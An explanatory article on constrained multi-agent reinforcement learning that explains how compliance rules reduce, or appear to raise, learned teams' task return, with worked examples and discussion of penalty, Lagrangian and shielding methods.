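# Do compliance rules reduce the task performance of learned multi-agent policies? Evidence from constrained reinforcement learning

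## The question and the terms it needs

In constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles, units in a game) learn by trial and error to do a task while obeying a rule, such as a speed limit, a ban on collisions or a cap on a shared resource. A rule takes options away, so one would expect a team that obeys it to get less done than a team that ignores it. Anyone imposing such a rule wants to know how much less. The obvious test is to train the same team twice, with and without the rule, and compare the scores. The difference is hard to interpret because it combines performance that the rule makes impossible with performance that was possible under the rule but that training failed to find.

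In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes something of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A warehouse robot might receive one point for every parcel it delivers. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In current work a neural network usually plays this part, and training adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the reward summed over an episode is the return, the usual measure of task performance. Chance enters both the surroundings and the policy, so "the return of a policy" means its average over many episodes. (Theorists often multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 before summing. The argument below works either way.)

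Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the standard model of a cooperative team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. All agents act at the same moment, each sees only its own part of the scene, and the team receives a single joint reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent, each mapping that agent's own history of observations to its actions. On Amato's count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 256 deterministic policies for a task of three steps, so a pair of agents has 65,536 joint policies. At five steps the pair has about 1.8 × 10^19. Nobody finds the best joint policy of a realistic task by checking every one, and learners normally stop at a policy that is worse than the best.

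Most learners for such teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm can use any helpful information, including the full state of the scene and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own information. The usual choice when no rule applies is MAPPO, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested on four benchmarks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. It extends proximal policy optimisation, a single-agent method that keeps each change to the policy small. MAPPO trains two networks. The policy network picks an agent's action from that agent's own observation. The value network estimates the return from a given state, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.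 Because the value network is not used after training, it can take in global information that the agents will never see. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO matched or outperformed competing methods in most of the environments they tried, with little tuning, and they recommend this family of methods as a strong baseline.

Constrained reinforcement learning represents a rule as a cost, which the environment emits alongside the reward. The cost counts violations or measures their size, for example one unit per collision or per step above the speed limit. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for dividing a shared rule among agents, adds a non-negative cost function and a limit d on the cost of an episode to the ordinary cooperative task. The team then looks for the highest return among joint policies that stay within d. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning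 in Imagination*, state the same problem with the limit on the expected cost per episode, so a single bad episode does not by itself break the rule. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, instead give each agent its own costs and limits, and call a joint policy feasible if it satisfies all the limits.

### The best return a rule leaves attainable

Write R(π) for the expected return of a joint policy π and C(π) for its expected cost per episode. The best return attainable under the limit is then

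V(d) = the maximum of R(π) over all joint policies π with C(π) ≤ d,

and V(∞) is the same maximum with the limit removed. Every policy that competes for V(d) also competes for V(∞). The best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of a larger set that contains it, so V(d) ≤ V(∞), and for the same reason V can only fall or stay level as d shrinks. In a cooperative team, in other words, a rule never raises the attainable optimum. The argument uses no facts about the task or the learning algorithm. It does need the same reward on both sides, and it needs the same pool of policies.

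A study can easily break that last condition by accident. In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, the agents normally exchange messages. When the two agents that jointly move a simulated two-legged robot had to act without messages, under the same speed limit, their average reward fell from 2527 to 982. The size of the drop is uncertain because the three runs without messages had a standard deviation of 1303. A study that let only its unconstrained team communicate would wrongly attribute a loss like that to the rule.

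The difference V(∞) − V(d) is the unavoidable loss. It is zero whenever at least one of the best policies already obeys the rule. This can be true even when the constraint is binding, meaning that the unconstrained team would break it. If two routes through the warehouse are equally fast and one crosses a forbidden zone, a team trained without the rule may well choose the forbidden route. A ban then changes the team's behaviour without reducing deliveries.

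For a single agent, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best return is a concave function of how far the constraint is shifted. Each equal tightening of d therefore lowers V by at least as much as the one before. Their proof depends on being able to blend two policies into one whose return and cost both lie between those of the original two.

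Teams cannot always do this. Suppose two robots need to use the left corridor together half the time and the right corridor together the other half. If each tosses its own coin, they will enter different corridors on half their trips, on average. Chen, Zhou and Huang prove in *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that strong duality, which Paternain and colleagues derive from concavity, fails in constrained cooperative teams. They trace the failure to the fact that the agents' policies multiply together. The inequality V(d) ≤ V(∞) still holds, since it requires only that one set contain another. But the expectation that the first steps in tightening the constraint will reduce performance only slightly does not carry over to teams.

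### Reading a measured gap

V(d) and V(∞) are properties of the task, and outside toy problems nobody knows either. What researchers have are two trained policies: the unconstrained baseline with return R_u, and a policy trained under the rule with return R_c. Each figure is normally an average over several seeds, that is, independent training runs. Each policy also falls short of the best return available to it, and this learner's shortfall is

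s_u = V(∞) − R_u for the unconstrained baseline, and
s_c = V(d) − R_c for the constrained policy.

Solving both lines for the returns and subtracting gives

R_u − R_c = [V(∞) − V(d)] + s_c − s_u.

The measured gap equals the unavoidable loss, plus the constrained learner's shortfall, minus the unconstrained learner's shortfall.

A warehouse team might be able to make at most 10 deliveries per episode without a collision ban and 8 with it. Training is imperfect, so the trained policies make only 9 and 6, a gap of 3. The ban lowers the optimum by 2, the constrained policy falls 2 short of its optimum, and the unconstrained policy falls 1 short of its own, so the gap is 2 + 2 − 1. If both policies reached their optima, the gap would be 2. If only the constrained policy did, the gap would be 1, which understates how much the ban reduces deliveries.

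A reader sees only the 9 and the 6. These scores would appear if the ban left the best achievable score unchanged and the constrained learner fell 4 short of it (0 + 4 − 1), or if the ban lowered the best achievable score by 4 and the constrained learner reached it (4 + 0 − 1). The first case calls for longer training or a different algorithm, and the second for reconsidering the rule.

Shortfalls can also be large. On one hard map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, Yu and colleagues measured a median win rate of 88.3% for MAPPO and 9.4% for QMIX, an older and widely used learner. Neither was subject to a compliance rule. If a researcher had trained the baseline with one of these algorithms and the constrained team with an algorithm related to the other, the difference between algorithms could have obscured any effect of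 the rule.

A gap near zero is just as ambiguous. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies two four-legged robots that carry a load together through tight spaces. The constrained method earned about as much reward as the learner without explicit constraints, with a much lower constraint cost. The rule may not have reduced reward on this task, or it may have done so while the constrained method learned well enough to offset the loss. The baselines also seem to have had penalties for violations in their reward, so they too may have been trained to follow the rule.

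All this assumes that the constrained policy keeps the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit is outside the pool over which V(d) is the maximum, so it may earn more than V(d). Then s_c can be negative, and the sum no longer separates the effect of the rule from that of the training. Shmueli and Shperberg report a case on the two-legged robot with a cost limit of 5. Their standard method, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, produced a policy whose cost was 3.6 times the limit, or about 18, so that policy should be compared with V(18). The extra cost brought no visible gain in this case: the policy earned 1974, and two sets of runs with a fixed weight on cost earned 1954 and 1985 while staying within the limit. In other cases, exceeding the limit may increase what a policy earns.

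### When a rule appears to help

Sometimes the constrained team scores higher. In the cooperative setting, the formula allows this whenever the baseline's shortfall is large enough. With the same warehouse optima of 10 and 8, trained policies that score 5 without the rule and 7 with it give a gap of 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. More generally, a rule can seem to improve performance because training goes better with it, because self-interested agents reach a better equilibrium, or because the reward was a bad measure of performance.

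Better training probably explains another result of Shmueli and Shperberg, from a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight. The cost was the number of friendly units lost. After 100,000 steps of interaction, a learner that ignored cost won 63% of its battles, and the same learner with cost weighted equally to reward won 97%, over three runs each. Average cost fell from 5.28 units to 1.75, which is still some way from complying with the limit of zero.

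It is also a favourable case for a rule. Nearly every battle that the team fails to win is scored at the full eight units, so the cost signal reflects winning as well as casualties. At eight units per failed battle, the higher win rate alone accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.5 units saved. The learner that ignored cost might have caught up with more training. A rule of this sort can bring a team closer to an optimum that was already available without it.

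Self-interested agents are a real exception, because the reasoning behind V(d) supposes that one search picks every agent's policy for the good of the team. When each agent maximises its own return, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. This is also what some constrained methods aim for, among them the algorithm of Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. An equilibrium can lie well below the best joint outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration:

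| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect, and the total is 2. A ban on defection leaves only mutual cooperation, and the total rises to 6. This was already the highest total in the table, and the ban removes the incentive that kept the players from reaching it. If the ban binds only player A, then B defects, the total is 5, and A gets 0, which is less than the 1 A gets without any rule.

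Finally, a rule can lower the return while improving the outcome people care about, if the reward doesn't fully measure that outcome. Suppose the warehouse reward counts every parcel that reaches the loading bay, whatever its condition. Without a collision ban, the robots bring in 10 parcels, 4 of them crushed on the way. With the ban, they bring in 8, all intact. The return drops from 10 to 8, as the inequality V(d) ≤ V(∞) allows, while the number of parcels fit to ship rises from 6 to 8. The inequality applies only to the reward as written, so a manager who cares about intact parcels has to count those separately.

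## Writing a rule as a constraint

A cost function can fail to capture the intent of a rule, just as a reward can fail to capture the intent of a task. A person can understand most of what "avoid collisions" requires without further explanation. For a learning algorithm, the designer also has to specify how to count collisions, how many steps to sum them over, and whether to total them for each robot or for the whole team. These choices determine which policies comply, so they also affect how much return is lost by following the rule.

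The standard format is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each action incurs costs besides the quantity to optimise. In the single-agent version that *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) sets out, a decision-maker minimises one expected cost while keeping several others below bounds fixed in advance. For a team with a reward to maximise, this is the problem that defines V(d):

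maximise R(π) over joint policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) writes rules as constraints for a team whose members see different parts of the scene. All agents share one objective, and each rule has its own cost and limit.

Because C(π) is an expected value, a policy can include planned violations of the rule and still satisfy the constraint. Suppose a robot delivers two parcels per trip by a shortcut through a forbidden zone and one parcel by the permitted route. If the limit is 0.5 violations per trip, the best policy is to choose the route by coin toss before each trip. The robot then enters the forbidden zone on half its trips, which exactly meets the limit, and delivers an average of 1.5 parcels per trip. According to *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), which applies the format to robot swarms, the optimal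 policy is in general randomised.

A team can exploit this fully only if its members act on the same coin flip. Suppose a parcel takes two robots to carry. If both take the shortcut, they deliver it and commit one violation. If both take the long route, they arrive too late but commit no violation. If they split up, they deliver nothing and commit one violation. Under a limit of 0.5 violations per trip on average, robots that share a fair coin deliver an average of 0.5 parcels per trip. Robots that randomise separately do best when each takes the shortcut on about 29% of trips, but both take it, and so deliver the parcel, on fewer than 9%.

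Khan and Subramanian state that strong duality holds in their team model, meaning that a suitable fixed penalty per unit of cost gives the same optimal value as the limit itself. Yet their agents randomise independently, and Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of strong duality to independent randomisation. In the parcel example, the best penalty is one parcel per violation above the limit, with an equal credit for each violation below it. The optimal value is then 0.5 parcels, while agents that randomise separately under the limit achieve less than 0.09. Khan and Subramanian's theorem seems to hold only if every agent can see a shared random signal.

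### Discounted or undiscounted cost

Many definitions of a constraint discount later violations in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so about 150 violations at that step would count as much as one at the start. A policy can therefore meet a limit on the discounted total by delaying its violations.

A common rule of thumb sets the effective horizon, the stretch of time that a discounted sum really covers, at 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) shows that this horizon covers about 63% of the total weight. Covering 95% takes about 300 steps. A discounted limit is therefore a poor match for a rule that must hold throughout a long shift.

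An undiscounted limit is easier to interpret. Alatur and colleagues use episodes of H steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and a limit between 0 and H. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the limit is the average number of violating steps allowed per episode.

The scale of the cost also needs checking, because studies define it differently. Tabas and colleagues multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average per step. Yang, Jin and colleagues omit this factor in *DeCOM*, a method for cooperative teams under constraints. If γ = 0.99 and each violation has a cost of 1, a team that breaks the rule at every step of an endless episode has a total cost of 1 on the first scale and 100 on the second. A limit of d = 1 would therefore allow constant violations on the first scale, but only 1% of the maximum discounted cost on the second.

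### Average, per-episode and peak cost

Even when the time span is fixed, an average gives little information about how violations are distributed across episodes. The table compares two teams over 100 episodes each. Team A commits one violation in every episode, while Team B commits ten in each of ten episodes and none in the other ninety.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per episode | 1 | 1 |
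| Episodes with no violation (compliance rate) | 0% | 90% |
| Episodes with at most one violation | 100% | 90% |
| Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 10 |

Both teams satisfy C(π) ≤ 1. If the rule means "no violations", B is far better. If one violation in an episode is tolerable but many are not, A is better. A limit of one violation per episode would accept A and reject B. Readers who are told only that "the constraint was satisfied" cannot tell how well a team follows either version of the rule.

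A stricter formulation requires the rule to hold at every step, not just on average. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, express this as h ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state. Agents can satisfy this condition now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. For example, a vehicle may be inside its lane but moving too fast for any steering to keep it there. The team therefore has to stay within a smaller region, the controlled invariant set, from which some joint policy can keep the rule indefinitely. Li and Azizan's agents maximise reward inside that region and only try to limit violations outside it.

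The size of the region the team finds affects its return. Li and Azizan enlarge the region by improving one agent's policy at a time, because searching over all joint actions takes too much computation as the team grows. The search can stop at a region smaller than the best one, depending on where it starts and the order of the agents. When it does, the team stops pursuing reward in some states that better coordination would have made safe. Imperfect learning causes this loss, but an observer could easily attribute it to the strictness of the rule.

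Constraining the peak cost, which is the largest cost in an episode, sets a limit on every step, because if the largest cost is acceptable, so are all the others. This takes less computation than constraining each transition separately. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that separate constraints make the computation grow nearly cubically with the length of the episode.

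Ordinary learners work with sums, so *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) rewrites the maximum cost as a sum. The method tracks the largest cost so far, M, and whenever M rises, the learner receives the increase as a new cost. Suppose the violations in an episode have costs of 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. M is then 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and the learner receives 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0. These add up to 5, the cost of the worst violation, whereas the original costs add up to 15. The method adds M to the state because the new cost of an action depends on earlier costs. In a team, an agent that observes only its own surroundings may not be able to determine M if another agent caused the largest cost.

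As a side effect, after a violation of size 5, further violations of that size or smaller add zero to the cost. A robot that has hit one shelf hard can then scrape every other shelf without adding to the cost. This does no harm if the limit is zero and the team meets it, but a team that still breaks the rule during training gets no signal to reduce its smaller violations. A second limit on the ordinary sum of violations would restore that signal.

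For a rule that scores each step as 0 or 1, M jumps to 1 at the first violation and stays there. Its average is then the share of episodes with any violation, which is 1 for team A and 0.1 for team B. A limit on expected peak cost therefore sets a minimum compliance rate. With graded costs, the average can hide extremes. If one episode has a peak of 10 and nine have no violations, the expected peak is 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* aims instead for constraints that hold with high probability.

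### How a standard algorithm changes the rule

Tabas and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, examined what the most common family of methods enforces. Their motivating example is a group of buildings on one power network. Each building's agent tries to lower its own energy bill without making its occupants uncomfortable, but together the buildings must keep the voltage at their shared connection within bounds. The original safety rule is C(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the whole system and C measures how far that state is beyond the bound.

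Primal-dual methods subtract C times a multiplier from each agent's reward and adjust the multiplier during training. If training converges, the discounted average of C is at most zero, but the rule requires C to be at most zero in every state. C is negative whenever the system is safely inside its bounds, so a margin at some times can offset a violation at others. Ignoring discounting, nine steps at 0.1 below the bound offset one step at 0.9 above it. Tabas and colleagues conclude that the discounted constraint limits neither the probability nor the severity of violations.

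Their correction keeps the algorithm and changes the penalty. To limit how often violations occur, it replaces C with an indicator, which is 1 if C reaches a tolerance δ and 0 otherwise, and subtracts the permitted frequency β. With β = 0.1, a violating step contributes 0.9 and any other step contributes −0.1, so the average is at most zero only if at most a tenth of the steps are violations. A step far inside the bounds no longer gets more credit than one just inside them.

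Tabas and colleagues limit severity using conditional value-at-risk, which at a level of 0.9 is the average cost over the worst 10% of cases. The new penalty is max(C − α, 0) − η, where C is the cost, α is a threshold and η is an allowance. Keeping the average penalty at or below zero guarantees that the conditional value-at-risk at that level is at most α + 10η. This guarantee is tightest when α equals the 90th percentile of the cost, which is unknown before training, so they estimated it from a trial run with α set to zero.

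Both guarantees still discount the future, and both apply to time steps. A policy allowed to violate the rule in a tenth of the steps can violate it in every episode, giving a per-episode compliance rate of 0%. To constrain whole episodes, the indicator would have to be defined over episodes, for instance with the running maximum.

The experiment used two agents in a simple simulated plane. Each earned more reward the closer it came to its own target, and the sum of all their coordinates had to stay at or below zero. The targets lay outside the safe region, so the agents could not both arrive without breaking the rule. With δ and β both at 0.1, the agents reached a policy within the permitted violation frequency sooner with the corrected penalty than with the original. Changing the value network to estimate reward and cost separately shortened the time further.

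In the test of severity, which bears more directly on performance, the corrected penalty drove the bound on the worst-case average to its target. The original penalty produced a policy that took less risk than the target allowed and earned less reward. The mismatch that in theory permits severe violations therefore made the policy too cautious in this test. Tabas and colleagues present these results as training curves for one small task, without a table of final returns. The two penalties also impose different limits, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

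### Whose cost and whose reward

Yang and colleagues maximise the team's average return while keeping its average cost below a limit. Averaging hides differences between agents, just as it hides differences between episodes. If four robots have an average limit of one violation each, one robot can commit all four. Gu and colleagues set a limit for each agent, which that robot would exceed.

Other rules limit a cost that belongs to the group rather than to any single agent. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents collect treasure, and the cost is the largest difference in distance travelled between any two agents. In another, based on about a million ride-hailing orders from the Chinese city of Chengdu, 500 simulated vehicles must limit the mismatch between where idle vehicles are and where customers want them. Where agents must avoid three unsafe regions, by contrast, Yang and colleagues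 give each region its own cost and limit, so that staying out of one cannot make up for entering another.

Agents with separate limits can still depend on each other. For example, whether one robot collides with another depends on how both move. Alatur and colleagues call constraints coupled if their values depend on the agents' joint actions. One agent's choice then changes what the others may do, which affects what counts as a solution.

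In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the joint policy satisfies the constraints, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy in a way that still satisfies them. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) defines it for players who each have their own payoff. Li and Azizan apply the same condition to a team with one shared objective.

This restriction on changes can greatly reduce output. Suppose two machines share a power cap of 10 units, and each could use 10 by itself. Machine A packs two parcels per unit and machine B packs one. Without the cap they pack 30 parcels. With it, the best plan gives all the power to A and packs 20. If B has all the power instead, they pack 10, and neither machine can raise the total by changing only its own power use. A would breach the cap by drawing any power, and B would pack less by drawing less. This plan is a generalised Nash equilibrium, but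 it produces half the output attainable under the cap. Of the 20 parcels lost, 10 are unavoidable under the cap, and the other 10 are lost because the learner did not reach the best plan.

Li and Azizan's guarantee allows outcomes like this. They prove that an idealised version of their algorithm, for finite and deterministic problems, converges to a policy that no agent can improve alone, but they do not claim that this is the team's best policy. Without the cap, improving one machine at a time would have led to the optimum of 30.

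If each machine is instead rewarded for its own output, every division that uses the full 10 units is an equilibrium, and the equilibrium condition gives no reason to prefer one over another. More complicated games may have no equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the classical existence guarantees to Debreu in 1952, for players with different constraints, and Rosen in 1965, for players who share them. Debreu's guarantee requires each player's payoff to be quasiconcave in that player's own strategy, and Rosen's requires it to be concave. The return of a neural network policy is generally neither as a function of the network's weights. Existence is less of a concern when players share a reward, because any best feasible joint policy is an equilibrium.

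### From written norms to costs

Laws and company policies rarely assign a number to each step. Traffic law may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit a right turn if it is safe. Applying this rule requires knowing that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as safe.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to determine whether an agent's actions violate norms. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. At each step, the system adds the facts of the current state and checks whether the norms provably forbid the agent's action. If they do, a "non-compliance function" returns a fixed penalty; otherwise it returns zero. The designer therefore doesn't have to list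 every forbidden combination of state and action.

Neufeld tested this with a single agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. The norms required the agent to be "benevolent" and stated that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. After 9,000 training games, an agent without the norms ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game over 1,000 test games, while agents that learned with the penalty ate 0.142. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat ghosts, their behaviour matched that of the agent without norms, as it should if the translation handles exceptions.

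The average score hardly changed, from 441.71 without the norms to 433.74 with them, although the agent played quite differently. A ghost is worth 200 points, and the agent lost about 142 points per game by eating fewer of them. But its share of games won rose from 68.5% to 82.0%, and because a win scores 500 and a loss −500, this added about 135 points per game. Since a win and a loss differ by 1,000 points, a difference of 8 points in the average over 1,000 games is within the noise.

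The translation loses some of the norms' meaning. If two norms conflict and one overrides the other, the agent is not penalized for breaking the weaker one. That is reasonable in Neufeld's example of a parent who speeds to save a dying child, but less so if the agent caused the conflict, because the penalty then doesn't discourage it from creating such situations.

Norms about what to do after a breach are harder to write as constraints. Suppose robots must stay out of a zone, and any robot that enters anyway must drive slowly. Entering slowly and entering fast both violate the main duty, so they incur the same penalty, and the instruction to drive slowly has no effect. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases this way.

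A rule can also be written without a numerical cost. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, models reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. Solvency law, accounting standards and a firm's internal policies define which pairs of state and joint action are permitted. A joint policy is feasible only if, with probability 1, it stays within this permitted set at every step. If the pricing agent proposes terms that would push the firm's capital below the legal minimum, those terms are ruled out, however high the expected profit.

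Such a set does not allow violations to be averaged or discounted, and it can express rules about combinations of actions. Dong argues that any joint policy can be made compliant by replacing each forbidden joint action with the nearest permitted one. This assumes that every state has a permitted action. The assumption can fail, as in Li and Azizan's example of a speeding vehicle, which may have no permitted action left by the time it is about to leave its lane.

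The set also records only whether an action is allowed, so it cannot rank two breaches. Dong acknowledges that real institutions use temporary waivers and softer limits that the set does not represent. The experiments also do not measure how much such a rule reduces a learned policy's performance, because the agents were language models following fixed prompts. In tests on 500 synthetic contracts, the version with dedicated oversight agents earned slightly more per unit of capital than the version without them, 0.83 against 0.81 on a normalised scale. Both versions had agents that enforced the capital rules, so the comparison measures only the value of an extra check.

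## Choosing how training enforces the rule

A constraint defines which joint policies comply, but not how a learner should find a good one among them. Two training methods given the same rule can end with very different returns. Most current work subtracts a penalty (fixed or adjusted during training) from the reward, restricts each update to policies that seem to comply, or blocks forbidden actions. These methods offer different guarantees, and each can reduce the team's return more than the rule requires.

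### A fixed penalty

The simplest method multiplies the cost by a constant λ and subtracts the result from the reward, so that the team maximises R(π) − λC(π). Any ordinary learner can do this, because the team still has a single number to maximise. The constant sets how much reward the team will give up to avoid a violation. If a violation lowers the total by 0.4 and a lost time step lowers it by 0.1, a team that optimises perfectly will commit a violation whenever it saves more than four steps.

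This method has a better guarantee than its simplicity suggests. Suppose π* maximises R(π) − λC(π), and take any policy π that costs no more than π*. Then

R(π) ≤ R(π*) − λ[C(π*) − C(π)] ≤ R(π*).

So π* earns the highest return of any policy whose cost is no higher than its own. The argument holds for teams as well as single agents. However, the designer chooses λ, while training determines the cost. Paternain and colleagues note that each set of penalty coefficients has a different optimal solution. If the limit is 5 violations, a team that settles at 2 sacrifices V(5) − V(2) unnecessarily, and a team that settles at 8 breaks the rule.

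Tuning the penalty more finely doesn't always help. For example, a robot might deliver two parcels per trip by a forbidden shortcut or one by the permitted route. If the penalty per violation is less than one parcel, the robot always takes the shortcut, and if it is more, the robot never does. Under a limit of 0.5 violations per trip, the best policy is to take each route half the time. But when the penalty is exactly one parcel, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so training doesn't steer the robot towards the equal split. A designer who raises the penalty until the violations stop gets one parcel per trip instead of 1.5.

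Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, measured how such penalties affect speed in a simulated factory. Each agent carries an item across a five-by-five grid of machines, has it processed four times in a partly fixed order, and leaves by an exit. Most cells hold only one agent, so the agents have to get out of each other's way. An agent earned 1 for each finished processing task and lost 0.1 per time step. Ritz and colleagues then added penalties of 0.2 for operating machines, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths and 0.4 for collisions. They trained ten networks per setting for 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps.

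With four agents, the penalty for path violations nearly eliminated them and did not change the number of steps the team needed. Collisions fell only under larger penalties, and the largest penalty slowed learning. The penalty meant to stop agents from queueing at the wrong machine lengthened the task, and larger penalties lengthened it more. Ritz and colleagues report these results as training curves, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

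None of these rules should reduce the best attainable performance by much. In this factory, using the wrong machine leaves an item unchanged, and an agent that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is, so a well-coordinated team gains nothing by doing either. The extra steps are therefore mostly due to agents failing to learn the best policy available under the rules. An agent that has yet to learn which machine it needs is penalized for every wrong guess and may respond by guessing less. The reward formula also seems to penalize correct uses of a machine, which would cut the reward for a finished task from 1 to 0.8.

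When Ritz and colleagues applied all three penalties together, four agents committed fewer violations and finished as quickly as before. Eight agents also committed fewer violations but needed more steps. The eight-agent result held for independent deep Q-networks (DQN), in which each agent learns the value of its own actions from its own reward, and for VDN and QMIX, two algorithms that learn from a shared reward.

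Introducing the penalties in stages removed much of this conflict. Training began with the task rewards and the path penalty, then added the other penalties after 2,000 and 3,000 episodes. By the end, the agents committed almost as few violations as agents trained with all the penalties from the start. The DQN agents were nearly as fast as agents trained without penalties. The QMIX agents recovered part of the lost speed, and the VDN agents recovered very little.

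A harder test used six agents and an emergency signal that required everyone to freeze. This rule does conflict with the task, because an agent that ignores the signal finishes sooner. With a penalty of 1 per violation from the start, the agents learned to obey the signal but failed to finish within 50 steps. When the penalty was introduced halfway through training, they obeyed the signal and still performed adequately. So the rule had not made the task impossible, and the earlier failure came from training. The timing of the penalty may not fully explain the difference, because Ritz and colleagues also reset the exploration rate to 0.25 at each change of reward, which gave the agents penalized later more trial and error.

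### A learned multiplier

A designer usually knows the acceptable amount of cost better than the price that would produce it. Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, take the limit d as given and let training find the price. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← [λ + η(measured cost − d)]+

Here η is a step size, and the brackets with the plus sign replace a negative result with zero. With a limit of 2, a measured cost of 6 and η = 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.2. Policy training then continues with the new multiplier. If the process settles, the cost either equals the limit or lies below it with a multiplier of zero. The method does not guarantee that the process will settle, or that the team will comply before it does.

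The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, and this delay can reduce return. While violations are above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the team is already improving. By the time violations fall to the limit, λ may be too high, and the team becomes more cautious than the rule requires until λ comes down again. The robot with the shortcut is an extreme case. If it always chooses the best route at the current λ, λ climbs to one parcel per violation and hovers there, while the robot switches between always and never taking the shortcut. Averaged over training, it can deliver 1.5 parcels at 0.5 violations. But an engineer has to deploy one version of the robot, and the compliant version delivers only one parcel.

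A limit of zero makes matters worse, because a cost that is never negative can never fall below it, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) used baselines with a limit of zero, a step size of 0.05 and, for one of them, a ceiling of one million on λ. If a team kept committing one violation per episode, λ would rise by 0.05 at every update. The size of the multiplier therefore affects return in its own right.

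MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts the idea to teams. The agents update their policies one after another in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. For each action, the algorithm estimates how much more reward and how much more cost it brings than expected, then subtracts λ times the extra cost from the extra reward. Each agent has a separate multiplier λ for each of its limits. As in MAPPO, a clipping rule keeps each policy change small.

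In the published pseudocode, these multipliers reset to zero each time an agent updates. *SafeDiSTL* distinguishes "stateful" multipliers, which carry over between updates, from multipliers that an algorithm solves for anew each time. MAPPO-Lagrangian as printed fits neither description, since it resets the multiplier and then takes only a few steps towards the right value, five in the experiments. Resetting keeps λ from rising endlessly under a zero limit, but five steps may leave it too low. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that early in training they can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly.

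### The duality gap

A team may be unable to reach its best compliant policy even with a perfect multiplier. For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, the team maximises R(π) − λ[C(π) − d]. The maximum is at least V(d), because the best compliant policy has C(π) ≤ d and so the penalty term cannot lower its score. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on V(d). The duality gap is D − V(d), where D is the lowest of these bounds.

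Paternain and colleagues proved that for a single agent the gap is zero under mild conditions, mainly that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. In the single-robot example, the lowest bound occurs at λ = 1 and equals V(0.5), or 1.5 parcels. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier. But different policies score equally well for the robot at λ = 1, so a zero gap isn't enough to identify the right one.

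The result does not always hold, even for one agent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case with a duality gap, in which the agent knows a probability in its model of the environment only to within a range and has to plan for the worst value in that range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

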